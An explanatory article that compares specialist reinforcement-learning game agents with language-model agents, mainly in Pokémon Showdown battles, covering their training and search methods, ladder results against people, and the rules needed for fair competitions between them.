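# Specialist reinforcement-learning game agents and generalist language-model agents: which generalises better, and what competitions can show

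## What are the two kinds of agent, and what would it mean for one to generalise better?

Game-playing programs are one of the oldest projects in artificial intelligence, and for most of that history each program played only one game. A program built for chess, Go or poker became very strong at that game but could not play any other. With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, one can describe a game in words and ask for a move without having trained the model on that game.

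The two kinds of agent are usually called specialists and generalists. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025), which tests agents on a party game about word clues, defines a generalist as a general-purpose model that plays "out-of-the-box", with no fine-tuning for the game, and a specialist as anything designed for the task. These definitions roughly match those used in the rest of the field.

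Specialist agents tend to be much stronger at the game they were trained on, while language models can attempt far more games. In Pokémon battles, where two players send teams of creatures against each other, *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest specialists compete with top human players but are not yet superhuman. Those same networks cannot play noughts and crosses. A language model can try noughts and crosses, poker or a newly invented game, but it will often play badly. In chess, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) puts Gemini-3.1-Pro at about 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol at about 2071 on the blitz scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. A rating of 2200 is good for an amateur but poor compared with chess engines, which have been stronger than any human for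 about twenty years. Google and OpenAI also have newer models than these two, so their best models probably play at least this well.

### Training, looking ahead, and reading the rules

In reinforcement learning, a neural network plays a great many games, at first more or less at random, and an algorithm keeps adjusting it to make moves that tended to go with winning more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses a move based on what the agent observes.

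In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained a fairly typical specialist agent to play Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player who draws the wrong card without a "Defuse" in hand loses. The network takes in 512 numbers, such as the player's own hand, counts of the discards and the size of the opponent's hand. It outputs a probability for each of 186 possible actions, with the illegal ones masked off. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end, so it doesn't show which moves mattered. One of the algorithms Ananda Kumar tried addresses this with a "critic", a part of the agent that estimates the chance of winning from each position. The algorithm credits each move with the rise or fall in that estimate.

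The agent also needs an opponent. Ananda Kumar started with one that moves at random, for 250,000 games, and later switched to self-play, in which an agent plays copies or earlier versions of itself. In self-play the opponent gets harder to beat at the same pace as the agent improves, but the agent may become very good mainly at beating opponents that play like itself.

Many specialists also use search. Before moving, the program tries out candidate moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, then scores the position at the end of each line. This requires an exact model of the rules and a function for scoring positions. The scoring function doesn't have to be learned; programmers wrote the one in IBM's Deep Blue by hand.

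Most of the field's famous results came from specialists. The five described here each played only one game. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined search with trained networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Libratus beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player version in 2019. Also in 2019, AlphaStar reached the level of top professionals in StarCraft II, a real-time war game.

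A language-model agent uses a network that has learned to continue text from a vast amount of writing on many subjects. Ordinary software called a harness connects the network to the game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness for chess. Each turn, it sends the model the position and the moves so far in standard notation and requests one move, without listing the legal ones. If the reply is illegal, the harness reports only that the move was invalid. The model loses the game after four failures in a row.

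Harnesses can do much more than that. Karten and colleagues also ran a race through the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a role-playing game. Frontier models with no harness completed effectively none of it, but the same models finished the course once a harness supplied memory, planning and route-finding. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and if people built the harness for one game, the "generalist" agent is already partly specialised.

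### Why a predictable player loses

Chess players can see the whole position, but in poker, Exploding Kittens and Pokémon battles, the opponent's cards or team stay hidden until play reveals them. These are games of imperfect information, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as games where a player cannot tell several possible states apart and so must use the same policy in all of them. This makes it harder to look ahead, because the player has no single known position to start from.

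Rock–paper–scissors is about the smallest such game, since neither player sees the other's throw before choosing. *Blackwell Games* gives the crudest example of a predictable strategy, "always throw stone", which loses to "always throw paper". Milder habits can be exploited too. If a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who notices can throw paper every round and, on average, win half the rounds, draw a quarter and lose a quarter. At one point per win and minus one per loss, the opponent gains an average of a quarter of a point per round while the habit lasts.

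A rock-paper-scissors player can avoid being exploited by choosing each shape at random one third of the time. Every reply then wins, draws and loses equally often, so the opponent cannot gain an advantage on average. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that this even mix is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player game with strictly opposed interests (a zero-sum game), an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value on average against any opponent. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) calls this "unbeatability" and notes that the guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

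Researchers measure the distance from equilibrium as exploitability. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) defines this as the sum of what each player would earn with the best possible reply to the other. The sum is zero at equilibrium. It is a quarter of a point when the rock-lover above is paired with a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often.

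In rock–paper–scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability cannot be beaten on average, but only breaks even against somebody who always throws rock. A player who has spotted that pattern wins every round. Human competitors have plenty of such patterns, and serious players look for them. So even in a game this simple, the safest strategy against everyone is different from the one that wins most against a given field of opponents.

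Two scores common in this literature, Elo and GXE, both measure a player's strength in one game relative to one pool of opponents. Elo ratings are calculated from match results so that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to take roughly three quarters of the available match points. GXE, used on the battle site Pokémon Showdown, estimates a player's chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent. The best specialist that Karten and colleagues had released by December 2025 has an estimated GXE against human players of 82% under first-generation Pokémon rules and 71% under ninth-generation rules.

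### Five kinds of change

To generalise is to do well on something that training did not include. A test can differ from training in many ways, and people who argue about specialists and generalists often have different ones in mind. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) write, "Strong performance within one game and transfer to another are separate achievements." They sort tests by what the tester held back from training: a map, a mode of play, or a whole game. Adding new opponents at the narrow end and the world outside games at the broad end gives five kinds of change.

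1. A new opponent. The rules and the starting point stay as they were, and the other player has different habits.
2. A new starting position or team. Pokémon players build their teams from more than a thousand species, so nearly every battle begins somewhere new. Chess normally begins in the same place, but testers can alter that. When the models in Game Arena all turned out to favour the Sicilian Defence, the organisers added a version that starts from twenty popular openings.
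3. A changed rule set. The game is still recognisable, but some moves, goals or payoffs differ, as they do between the dozens of formats on Pokémon Showdown.
4. A new game.
5. A task outside games, such as writing software.

The order does not rank difficulty. Luo and colleagues warn that a new mode can change the rules a great deal, while two games with different titles may share most of their controls and aims.

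Consider a three-line program that throws rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. No opponent can beat it on average, so no strategy does better in the worst case against a new opponent. If the scoring changes so that a win with rock counts double, an opponent who always throws rock takes an average of a third of a point per round from the program. The correct mix is now half paper, a quarter rock and a quarter scissors, but the program has no way to find it. The program also cannot play noughts and crosses, because it can only output rock, paper or scissors.

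A language model might well do worse against the first opponent, who could exploit any bias in its throws. But it can take in the new scoring rule and name a square on the board. Which of the two agents generalises better therefore depends on what changes.

The same thing happens at full scale. Ananda Kumar's network has no input for a knight and no output for moving one, so playing chess would require replacing its input and output layers and training it again. *Game-TARS* (2025) identifies tying an agent's actions closely to one environment as a bottleneck for generalisation. Within its own game, though, the agent copes with opponents quite unlike the copies of itself it trained against. Ananda Kumar's agents won 8.5 games for each one they lost to the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 6.5 for each loss to Gemma-4-31B, with both sides seeing the same information. Those are small open models,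 so the result is only weak evidence about the strongest ones.

"A new opponent" can also mean more than one thing. When Ananda Kumar mixed fixed outside opponents into the training, the agents became the hardest to beat for all four outsiders in the tests, which were a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models. But in a playoff among twenty trained agents, they finished 17.7th on average.

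With language models, a different complication is deciding which games count as new. Chess is new to a model only in the sense that nobody trained it specially to play, since the text it learned from is full of chess. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) reports that asking a model directly for its moves does not work very well on games absent from its training data. A model's ability to attempt any game therefore does not mean that it carries skill into a new one. Rankings among language models do not carry over reliably from one game to another either. In Game Arena's early 2026 tables, which each ranked ten models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and eighth at poker, where it lost chips overall, and GPT-5.2 came first at poker and fourth at chess.

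### A network, a training method, or a builder of agents

Some of the disagreement is about what is supposed to be general. One candidate is a trained network with a single fixed set of learned numbers, called weights. Language models are said to be general in this sense, and so was Gato, a 2022 DeepMind network that used the same weights to play Atari games, control robots and produce text. Luo and colleagues caution that a network's performance on many games it trained on does not show how well it would play a new one, which requires a separate test.

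A training method can also generalise, even when the networks it produces do not. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program, uses one configuration on more than 150 tasks but learns a separate network for each. AlphaZero's method produced champions at chess, Go and shogi, but its chess network could not play Go. People who say that reinforcement learning generalises across games usually mean the method, while those who say that language models do usually mean the network, so both can be right about the same two agents. To play a new game, the reinforcement-learning agent needs another training run, while the language model needs a written description.

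In some recent work, the generalist is a system that builds agents. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write and run software) a description of a game, a raw interface and an empty file. The agents experimented for as long as they chose and wrote programs that then played without further calls to the model. In three sessions on the strategy game Civilization, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that each won all 16 test games against a single built-in opponent. In StarCraft II, its three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games against a built-in opponent that is allowed to cheat.

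Astra is a general model, but the game-playing programs it writes are narrow. The win rate of its Civilization programs fell to 74% of decided games under seven other conditions, mainly because they did worse when a second opponent joined. The StarCraft II programs it had developed against the "Elite" opponent won at most one game in six against the "Insane" one. Beating a game's built-in opponents is also much easier than beating the best specialist bots. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each of several models one hour to write a bot for the older StarCraft: Brood War. Astra's bot did best, winning 7% of its games against three of the strongest bots written by people. The two studies used different games, opponents and time limits, so their results do not conflict.

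## How does each kind of agent choose a move?

Pokémon battles are useful for comparing how the two kinds of agent choose moves, because people have built strong specialists for them and language models are trained on a lot of text about them. Most of the research uses Pokémon Showdown, a free website that simulates the battles from the video games and has thousands of players a day.

### The rules, and one turn to follow

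Each player has a team of six Pokémon, with one active at a time. On a normal turn, a player either uses one of the active Pokémon's four moves or switches to one of the other five, so there are about nine choices. A Pokémon faints when its hit points run out, and a player loses when all six have fainted. A battle usually lasts 20 to 100 turns.

Every move has a type, such as Ghost, Normal or Fighting, and every Pokémon has one or two. A good match of types doubles the damage of an attack, and a bad one can cancel it. Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, give the damage formula as

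damage = [ (2/5 × level + 2) × power × (A/D) ÷ 50 + 2 ] × other modifiers

where A is the attacker's attack statistic, D is the defender's defence statistic, and the other modifiers include the effect of type.

In most competitive formats, players build their own teams. For each Pokémon they pick the moves, a held item, an ability and a spread of statistics, which together are called a set. The opponent learns about the parts of a set only as they come into play. From the fifth generation of games onwards, Showdown shows both players the six species on each side before the battle starts. In the first four generations, each species stays hidden until it appears.

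Both players choose at the same time, and chance then decides much of what happens. According to *Foul Play* (Mariglia, 2025), an attack that hits does one of 16 equally likely amounts of damage, from 85% to 100% of the calculated figure. It also has about a 5% chance of being a critical hit, which does more damage. Attacks can also miss.

Showdown sorts battles into formats by game generation and tier. In OverUsed (OU), the main competitive tier, players bring their own teams but may not use the most powerful Pokémon. In random battles, the site gives each player a randomly generated team. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats each tier of each generation as a separate game.

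Here is a turn that builds on one of Mariglia's examples. The agent's Pokémon knows Shadow Ball, a Ghost move, and Brick Break, a Fighting move. The opposing Pokémon has 191 hit points left. Twelve of Shadow Ball's 16 damage values would knock it out, a 75% chance, while Brick Break would only dent it. But the opponent could switch to a Normal-type Pokémon, which takes no damage from Ghost moves and double damage from Fighting moves. Suppose the agent's chances of going on to win the battle are these:

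| | Opponent stays in | Opponent switches |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow Ball | 70% | 40% |
| Brick Break | 50% | 65% |

If the agent always plays Shadow Ball, an opponent who knows this will switch, leaving the agent with 40%. Always playing Brick Break guarantees 50%. The equilibrium strategy is to play Shadow Ball a third of the time and Brick Break two thirds of the time, which gives about 57% whatever the opponent does. An agent that can tell the opponent is about to stay in can play Shadow Ball and get 70%. In a real battle the agent isn't given this table, so it has to estimate the numbers or find a move without them.

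### Metamon learns from recorded battles

Metamon is a family of specialist networks from Grigsby and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin. A network takes in the battle so far and outputs a probability for each of nine actions, without looking ahead.

The first training data were battles between people. Showdown has logs going back more than a decade, but they record only what a spectator could see, which doesn't include either player's hidden sets. If a Pokémon never used its fourth move, for example, the log doesn't contain that move, even though the player could have chosen it.

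Grigsby and colleagues therefore rebuilt each battle from each player's side. Their program replays the log and fills in details the log doesn't reveal with guesses based on statistics about what people usually bring. It adds these guesses to the player's view from the first turn, then converts the result into the format of the live simulator. It discards battles with ambiguities it can't resolve. This produced about 950,000 one-sided records from 475,000 battles played between 2014 and September 2024. The collection had grown to 3.5 million records by the time the work was published in a journal, but the experiments used the smaller set.

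The network receives each turn as 87 words and 48 numbers. For the opponent, these describe only the active Pokémon, so anything else the opponent has shown has to come from earlier turns. The network is a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it processes the turns of the battle in order, including the opponent's past choices. On the example turn, if this opponent has switched out of danger every time so far, the network can give Brick Break a higher probability. Training favours any use of the history that leads to more wins, and there is no separately programmed step for predicting the opponent.

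The simplest way to train on such records is imitation, which raises the probability of whatever the human did. That copies weak players along with strong ones. To sort good decisions from bad, Grigsby and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded games without playing new ones. As in some of the Exploding Kittens agents, a critic estimates how well things will go, here after each possible action. For every recorded decision, training then tries to make this quantity small:

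−w × log π(a) − λ × Q̄

Here π(a) is the probability that the network assigns to the human's action a, and Q̄ is the critic's average estimate over the actions the network would choose. Setting w to 1 and λ to 0 gives plain imitation. In one reinforcement-learning version, w is 1 if the critic's estimate for the human's action is above Q̄, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a player in the logs chose Brick Break, and the critic's estimate for that move is 0.45, against an average of 0.55. Plain imitation would train the network to copy the move, but this version wouldn't, because w is 0.

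A λ above 0 also pushes the network towards any action that the critic rates highly. This is riskier, because the critic can badly overrate actions that rarely appear in the records. In tests against other programs, the reinforcement-learning versions did clearly better than the large imitation-only networks but differed little from one another.

Grigsby and colleagues then had their agents play each other on a private server and added those games to the data. This is risky for a network that adapts to its opponent's habits. When they trained one agent further on games against recent copies of itself, with realistic teams, it became much better at beating its earlier version but improved unevenly against people. In replays, it played people as if they were that earlier version.

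Self-play with deliberately odd teams worked better. The opening turns of those games look nothing like a normal battle, so the network can learn how the game works without changing its predictions about human opponents. The best agent in the study, SyntheticRL-V2, trained on about five million records, mostly from self-play. It still makes nonsensical choices in some long battles, particularly against rare teams or unusual strategies.

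### FoulPlay searches and learns nothing

FoulPlay, Mariglia's bot, is a specialist with no training at all. It guesses what the opponent is hiding and then searches ahead.

To guess the opponent's sets, FoulPlay starts with a long list of those that people use for each species and crosses off the ones that events in the battle rule out. For instance, a Pokémon that takes damage from a hazard on entering the field can't be holding Heavy-Duty Boots, an item that prevents this. The order in which two Pokémon move limits what the opponent's speed can be. When FoulPlay attacks, it knows its own A in the damage formula, so it can use the hit points lost to narrow down the opponent's D. It then fills in several complete versions of the opponent's team, favouring the likelier ones, and searches each as a separate game tree.

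Searching separate trees is a simplification because the opponent's sets are all known within each tree. The plan for later turns can therefore depend on facts the agent would not have.

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions by running many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position, picks a move for each player, draws one random outcome, and repeats these steps until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. A scoring function that Mariglia wrote rates this position, and the program includes the rating in the running average for every move chosen in that simulation.

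To pick moves during a trip, FoulPlay uses a rule called Decoupled Upper Confidence Bound applied to Trees, or DUCT. In its standard form, each player takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + C × √( ln N ÷ n(a) )

where Q(a) is that player's average result from the move so far, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and C is a constant that sets how much to explore.

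Suppose the search has visited the example position 100 times, trying Shadow Ball 60 times with an average of 0.55 and Brick Break 40 times with an average of 0.52. With C at 1, Shadow Ball scores 0.55 + 0.28 = 0.83 and Brick Break scores 0.52 + 0.34 = 0.86. The search tries Brick Break next despite its lower average, because a move with fewer tries has a larger amount added to its average.

The search chooses the opponent's move with the same calculation, using the opponent's own averages. "Decoupled" means that neither calculation uses the other side's current choice, which lets the search handle simultaneous moves. An earlier version of FoulPlay picked its own move first and then the opponent's reply, as if the opponent in the example turn knew about Shadow Ball before choosing. That version also searched every line to the same depth and could barely search beyond five turns. The current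 version usually follows the most promising lines for ten turns or more. However, DUCT doesn't always settle on the equilibrium mix of moves.

Chance makes the tree very wide. Suppose Shadow Ball goes first and the opponent stays in to use Tackle, a weak attack. Even without critical hits, this pair of moves has up to 140 outcomes. Twelve of Shadow Ball's 16 possible damage values knock the target out. Each of the other four may or may not also lower a defence statistic, and Tackle then does one of 16 amounts of damage in return. That adds 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 outcomes.

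Most of those differences hardly matter, so FoulPlay groups the damage values by whether the target faints and averages each group. The four values that don't make the target faint, 184, 186, 188 and 190, are averaged to 187. Mariglia's worked example has three final outcomes: the target faints (75%), it survives (20%), or it survives with lowered defence (5%). *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a search project for the official doubles format, does something similar. Its search player gets weighted sets of outcomes from the game engine for hypothesised positions.

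The term "specialist" has to include programs like FoulPlay, which aren't trained by reinforcement learning. FoulPlay's skill comes from its author's code and from published data about what people play, and it doesn't improve with practice. It still won one of the two battling formats in the 2025 PokeAgent competition. Somebody has to update the engine or the data for a format with different rules or different popular teams.

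### Jaxcalibur combines a trained network with search

*Jaxcalibur* (2026), a forum post of 28 August by a pseudonymous developer, describes the developer's specialist bot of the same name, which plays only ninth-generation random battles. The bot uses a network trained on millions of games of self-play and simulates thousands of possibilities each turn. The developer compares the design to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go without using human games.

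In AlphaGo Zero, the network looks at a position and outputs a probability P(a) for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. The estimate does the job of FoulPlay's hand-written scoring function. The probabilities guide the search through a rule called pUCT, which Jaxcalibur also uses. In its standard form, the search tries the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a))

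where c is again a constant for exploration and the other symbols mean the same as before.

In the same position after the same 100 visits, DUCT would try Brick Break next. But if the network gives Shadow Ball a probability of 0.8 and Brick Break 0.2, then with c at 1 the scores are 0.55 + 0.13 = 0.68 for Shadow Ball and 0.52 + 0.05 = 0.57 for Brick Break, so the search tries Shadow Ball next. The search spends most of its time on moves to which the network gives a high probability. It can still switch to Brick Break, because the bonus for Shadow Ball shrinks with every try, and if Shadow Ball's average also falls, Brick Break will have the higher score.

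AlphaGo Zero then trains its network to predict the moves the search selected and the result of the game, so that the next search starts from better guesses. A Pokémon bot also needs methods for handling hidden sets and simultaneous choices, neither of which occurs in Go. The random format makes hidden sets easier to handle. Mariglia notes that each Pokémon in that format has few possible sets, often under a dozen, and finds that FoulPlay, too, does best when it has reliable information about the opponent's team.

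Jaxcalibur's developer describes it as a fairly conservative player that prefers safe lines to bold predictions and is especially good in endgames, where it can calculate several turns ahead. It is weaker in long stalling battles, where players try to exhaust each move's limited number of uses, and it becomes predictable in some situations.

Wang (2024), in *Winning at Pokémon Random Battles Using Reinforcement Learning*, had already combined a network trained through self-play with Monte Carlo tree search for fourth-generation random battles.

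### PokéChamp puts a language model inside a search

PokéChamp, from Karten, Nguyen and Jin at Princeton, uses a general-purpose language model with no extra training on Pokémon. The harness around it runs a minimax search, which looks for the move with the best worst case. For a search one turn deep, it picks the move a that gives the highest value of

min over b of E[ V(x′) ]

where b is the opponent's reply, x′ is the position that follows, V is a score for that position, and E stands for the average over chance.

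The language model receives a text description of the battle, including recent turns, legal actions and a calculation of how many turns each attack needs for a knock-out, and proposes a few moves. The harness adds one suggestion from the damage calculation and another from a rule-based bot called Abyssal. Given a second prompt written from the opponent's side, the model predicts likely replies. A local copy of Showdown's simulator then computes the result of each pair of moves, using published statistics and the model's own estimates in place of the opponent's hidden details. The model scores the position at the end of each sequence of moves on factors such as how many Pokémon each side has left.

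Suppose that on the example turn the model proposes both attacks, predicts both replies and scores the results exactly as in the table. PokéChamp then compares the attacks' worst cases, 40% and 50%, and always plays Brick Break. Karten, Nguyen and Jin considered only fixed choices like this one, not random mixes, because computation and time were limited. On this turn, always playing Brick Break guarantees a winning chance about seven percentage points lower than the equilibrium mix does.

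The simulator also saves time by replacing chance events with their expected values. In the example, Shadow Ball does about 200 damage on average, and the target has 191 hit points. If the simulator uses that average, the target always faints, even though it would survive one time in four in the real game.

Karten, Nguyen and Jin checked the model's guesses against recorded human games. Its first choice matched the player's move 26% to 30% of the time and the opponent's move 13% to 16%. Random guessing would match about 7% of the player's moves and under 1% of the opponent's. Many positions have more than one good move, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

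With the same harness, PokéChamp won 84% of its games against Abyssal using GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and 56% using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A bot that used only the damage calculation, with no language model, won 44%. Some of these pairings had as few as 25 games, so Llama's advantage over the bare calculation could be luck, but GPT-4o's is unlikely to be. The language model clearly contributes a good deal, but so do the simulator, the usage statistics and the rule-based bot, which make PokéChamp partly specialised.

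A language model can also play without search. In *Porimon* (Zhuo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a prompt and answers with a move. The prompt contains descriptions of the known Pokémon, a text record of up to ten recent turns, and exact damage ranges from an outside calculator. On the example turn, the prompt would give Shadow Ball's damage as roughly 184 to 216 against a target with 191 hit points, but the model would have to judge the danger of a switch for itself. If its answer is not a legal move, the harness usually plays the move with the highest base power.

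What Porimon adds to earlier designs is a memory of finished battles. After each one, the model writes a summary and some tactical lessons. Before later moves, the harness looks up the three most similar battles on record and puts their lessons in the prompt. It measures the similarity of two Pokémon as

α × e^(−d) + (1 − α) × (traits in common ÷ all traits of either)

where d is the distance between their numerical statistics, the traits are type, ability and status condition, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. It then matches up the Pokémon on the two teams and averages.

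Zhuo and colleagues tested Porimon with GPT-5.6 Luna only against other programs, in eighth-generation random battles, with 500 battles per pairing. They turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. Porimon beat PokéLLMon, the 2024 language-model agent it builds on, by a margin that corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Porimon's design differs from PokéChamp's, but its new part, the memory, brought no statistically significant gain. The more detailed game information did help in a direct comparison of variants.

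### Results against people

The other agents have all played people on Showdown's public ranking, known as the ladder. PokéChamp's result is an Elo rating after 50 games. The other Elo figures are peaks, which somewhat overstate an agent's skill because they are recorded when it has been luckiest.

| Agent | Format | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's agent | Gen 4 random battles | by February 2024 | Elo 1693, 8th place |
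| PokéChamp with GPT-4o | Gen 9 OU | September 2024 | Elo above 1300 |
| Metamon (SyntheticRL-V2) | Gen 1–4 OU | December 2024 to March 2025 | GXE 64–80% |
| FoulPlay | Gen 9 OU | by 2025 | GXE 80%, Elo 1879 |
| FoulPlay | Gen 9 random battles | by 2025 | GXE 88%, Elo 2341 |
| Jaxcalibur | Gen 9 random battles | August 2026 | peak GXE 95.3%, Elo 2557 |

The ratings in the right-hand column can't be compared across formats, because each format has its own pool of players. For example, FoulPlay reached first place in Battle Factory, another format that supplies the teams, with a peak Elo of 1624. In ninth-generation random battles, a rating of 2341 put it no higher than the top 50.

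GXE also depends on the format. Grigsby and colleagues note that random battles attract more casual players, while few casual players play the OU formats of the early generations. An 80% chance of beating a random opponent is therefore harder to achieve in those OU formats. Luck also limits how high a player's GXE can be. *An Intro to Pokémon AI for Researchers* puts the very best players at 75% to 90% against a randomly drawn opponent, depending on the rules.

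The comparison is fairer within ninth-generation random battles, where Jaxcalibur is well ahead of FoulPlay's earlier results. During the three weeks Jaxcalibur played, however, one human, MichaelderBeste2, did better, holding first place about half the time, against a fifth of the time for Jaxcalibur, and reaching a GXE of 95.5%. The difference in GXE is too small to mean much, but the difference in time spent in first place is more informative. Jaxcalibur has reached the level of the best humans in this one format without clearly passing them.

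Metamon's results put it in the top 10% of active usernames, which isn't quite the same as the top 10% of people because many players use several names. The self-play data made a large difference. The strongest version without it had a GXE of 41% to 58%, depending on the generation. Grigsby and colleagues also ran direct matches between Metamon and the early-2025 version of FoulPlay, which avoids the problem of separate player pools. Over 300 battles per generation, Metamon won in the first two generations and drew in the third and fourth.

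PokéChamp's result needs the most careful reading, because the estimate of its strength leaves out games lost on time. Karten, Nguyen and Jin project a rating of 1300 to 1500 Elo, in the top 30% to 10% of players. Each player had 150 seconds for the whole battle plus up to 15 extra seconds a turn, and PokéChamp ran out of time in about a third of its games. It won 76% of the other games, or roughly half of all its games. The projection is a better measure of the quality of its moves than the full record, which better reflects its strength under the site's rules.

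In March 2025 the researchers tried a faster variant, which scored between 1150 and 1310. They suspect that popular teams had changed since GPT-4o was trained and that its old knowledge outweighed the updated statistics in the prompt. The variant also searched less, so the cause is unclear. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about what current models could do in the same harness.

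Metamon and PokéChamp played the ladder anonymously. In live demonstrations, people who knew they were facing PokéChamp noticed that it switched too often, and they worked out a strategy to exploit this. A ladder rating therefore measures how an agent does against opponents who don't suspect they are facing one, and may overstate how it would do against people who have studied it.

Anonymous tests will also become harder to run. Smogon, the community that sets Showdown's competitive rules, announced a compulsory register of bots in its *Initial policy on bots*, dated 9 October 2026. It plans to use the register to keep ordinary ranked play between humans, and it wants playing against a bot to be optional. Human opponents will more often know that they are playing a bot, which should make the test harder.

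## What rules does a fair competition between them need?

PokéChamp ran out of time in about a third of its ladder games. With more time, it would probably have had a much better record even if its moves were no better. Organisers of a competition between specialists and language models have to settle the time limit and several similar rules in advance, and their choices can favour one side.

### Choices that can decide the result

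A trained network that doesn't search, such as Metamon, needs very little time to choose a move. The time language models need varies widely. In tests that Karten and colleagues published in March 2026, GPT-5.2 produced about 4,270 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn of a Pokémon battle, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 54. A short time limit would probably hurt GPT-5.2 much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

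Without a time limit, the ranking doesn't reflect how slow an agent is. In several well-known projects, the harness froze the game while a language model thought, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 406 hours to finish Pokémon Blue. In the Pokémon Emerald race, the game keeps running while agents think. One compromise is to give each agent a fixed amount of time for the whole match, so it can save time on easy moves and use it on hard ones. The 2026 contest described in the Pokémon Trading Card Game AI Battle Challenge's *Is AI ready to take on The Pokémon TCG?* gives each player ten minutes per match.

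Both sides should also have the same information about the game, but a network needs the game as numbers and a language model needs it as text, and the conversion can remove much of the difficulty. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 video games for language models, includes Super Mario. Its harness gives the model the coordinates of obstacles and enemies. Mario runs to the right automatically, and the model only chooses how high he jumps. A model that had to read the screen and press every button would have a much harder task.

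Listing the legal moves is a similar kind of help. Game Arena's chess harness doesn't list them, while the software around Ananda Kumar's Exploding Kittens network masks every illegal move. If a contest only tests how well the agents choose moves, it seems fair to give the language model the list too. If it also tests whether they understand the rules, the specialist should play without its mask.

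The harness can also account for much of an agent's performance. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* notes that language models' successes in games often rely on elaborate software built for the game, and that performance drops sharply without it. General-purpose harnesses aren't necessarily an adequate substitute. Karten and colleagues found that coding harnesses such as Claude Code lost track of their progress in Pokémon Emerald. Organisers can give every model the same harness, which makes the models easier to compare, or let entrants build their own, which shows what each team can achieve.

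Game-specific training is harder to equalise. A specialist may have played millions of games, while a language model may have read thousands of pages of advice about the same game. Banning game-specific training would exclude most specialists but wouldn't remove what the language model learned from reading. A more practical rule is to allow any training on known games and then test the agents on something their developers couldn't prepare for.

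The two kinds of agent also cost money at different stages. Training a Metamon network is expensive by academic standards, but playing a game with the finished network costs little. A language model needs no special training, but its developer charges for every move. On a ladder with a slow clock, Karten and colleagues paid between $0.014 per battle for Qwen3.5 Plus and $1.247 for GPT-5.2. At those prices, 250 battles would cost $3.50 with Qwen3.5 Plus and $312 with GPT-5.2.

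Contests therefore often offer credits. The PokéAgent organisers gave out Google Cloud credits that included access to Gemini, and AIcrowd, which hosted a contest based on Orak, invited entrants to apply for credits from NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Credits help teams with little money, though they may steer entrants towards the sponsors' models.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues ran the PokéAgent Challenge from July to December 2025 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It had one track for Pokémon battles and another for racing through the opening of Pokémon Emerald.

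The battles took place on a separate Showdown server, so the agents didn't interfere with human players. They used two rule sets, first-generation OU and ninth-generation OU. The ninth generation has more to learn, because players of at least average skill regularly use about 117 species, compared with 45 in the first. First-generation battles hide more information and have fewer recorded human games to train on. Each rule set had its own ranking and final, so a team could win with an agent that played only one of them. Entrants also chose their own Pokémon, so the results reflect that choice as well as play.

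The organisers of the PokéAgent Challenge allowed almost any method. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, entrants could use outside language models if they documented them, and could train on 3.5 million recorded battles or through self-play. The *Official Competition Rules* permitted other data and pretrained models if everyone could get them at little or no cost, or if they met a "reasonableness" standard. Prize winners had to hand over code and trained weights so the organisers could reproduce their agents. The organisers could change any rule during the contest without notice.

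Players had 60 to 90 seconds per turn. Language-model agents often ran short of time and either switched to a simpler backup method or lost because their time ran out. After the contest, the organisers added a separate "Extended Timer" ranking, which gives agents almost unlimited time. The original results therefore measure a language model's speed as well as its skill, and the newer ranking is a better measure of skill alone.

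The organisers also kept their own agents on the ladder, which gave all entrants a shared set of opponents. These agents included simple rule-based bots, Metamon networks and, in the ninth-generation format, PokéChamp with various language models. The Metamon agents drew their Pokémon from about 10,000 team files per format, which made them weaker but more varied opponents.

Entrants could download some of these agents and practise against them. The organisers kept others private as held-out opponents, which entrants could play only on the ladder. This made it harder to tune an agent against them, but they weren't completely new, because a team could play a private agent many times during the months of practice and study the games.

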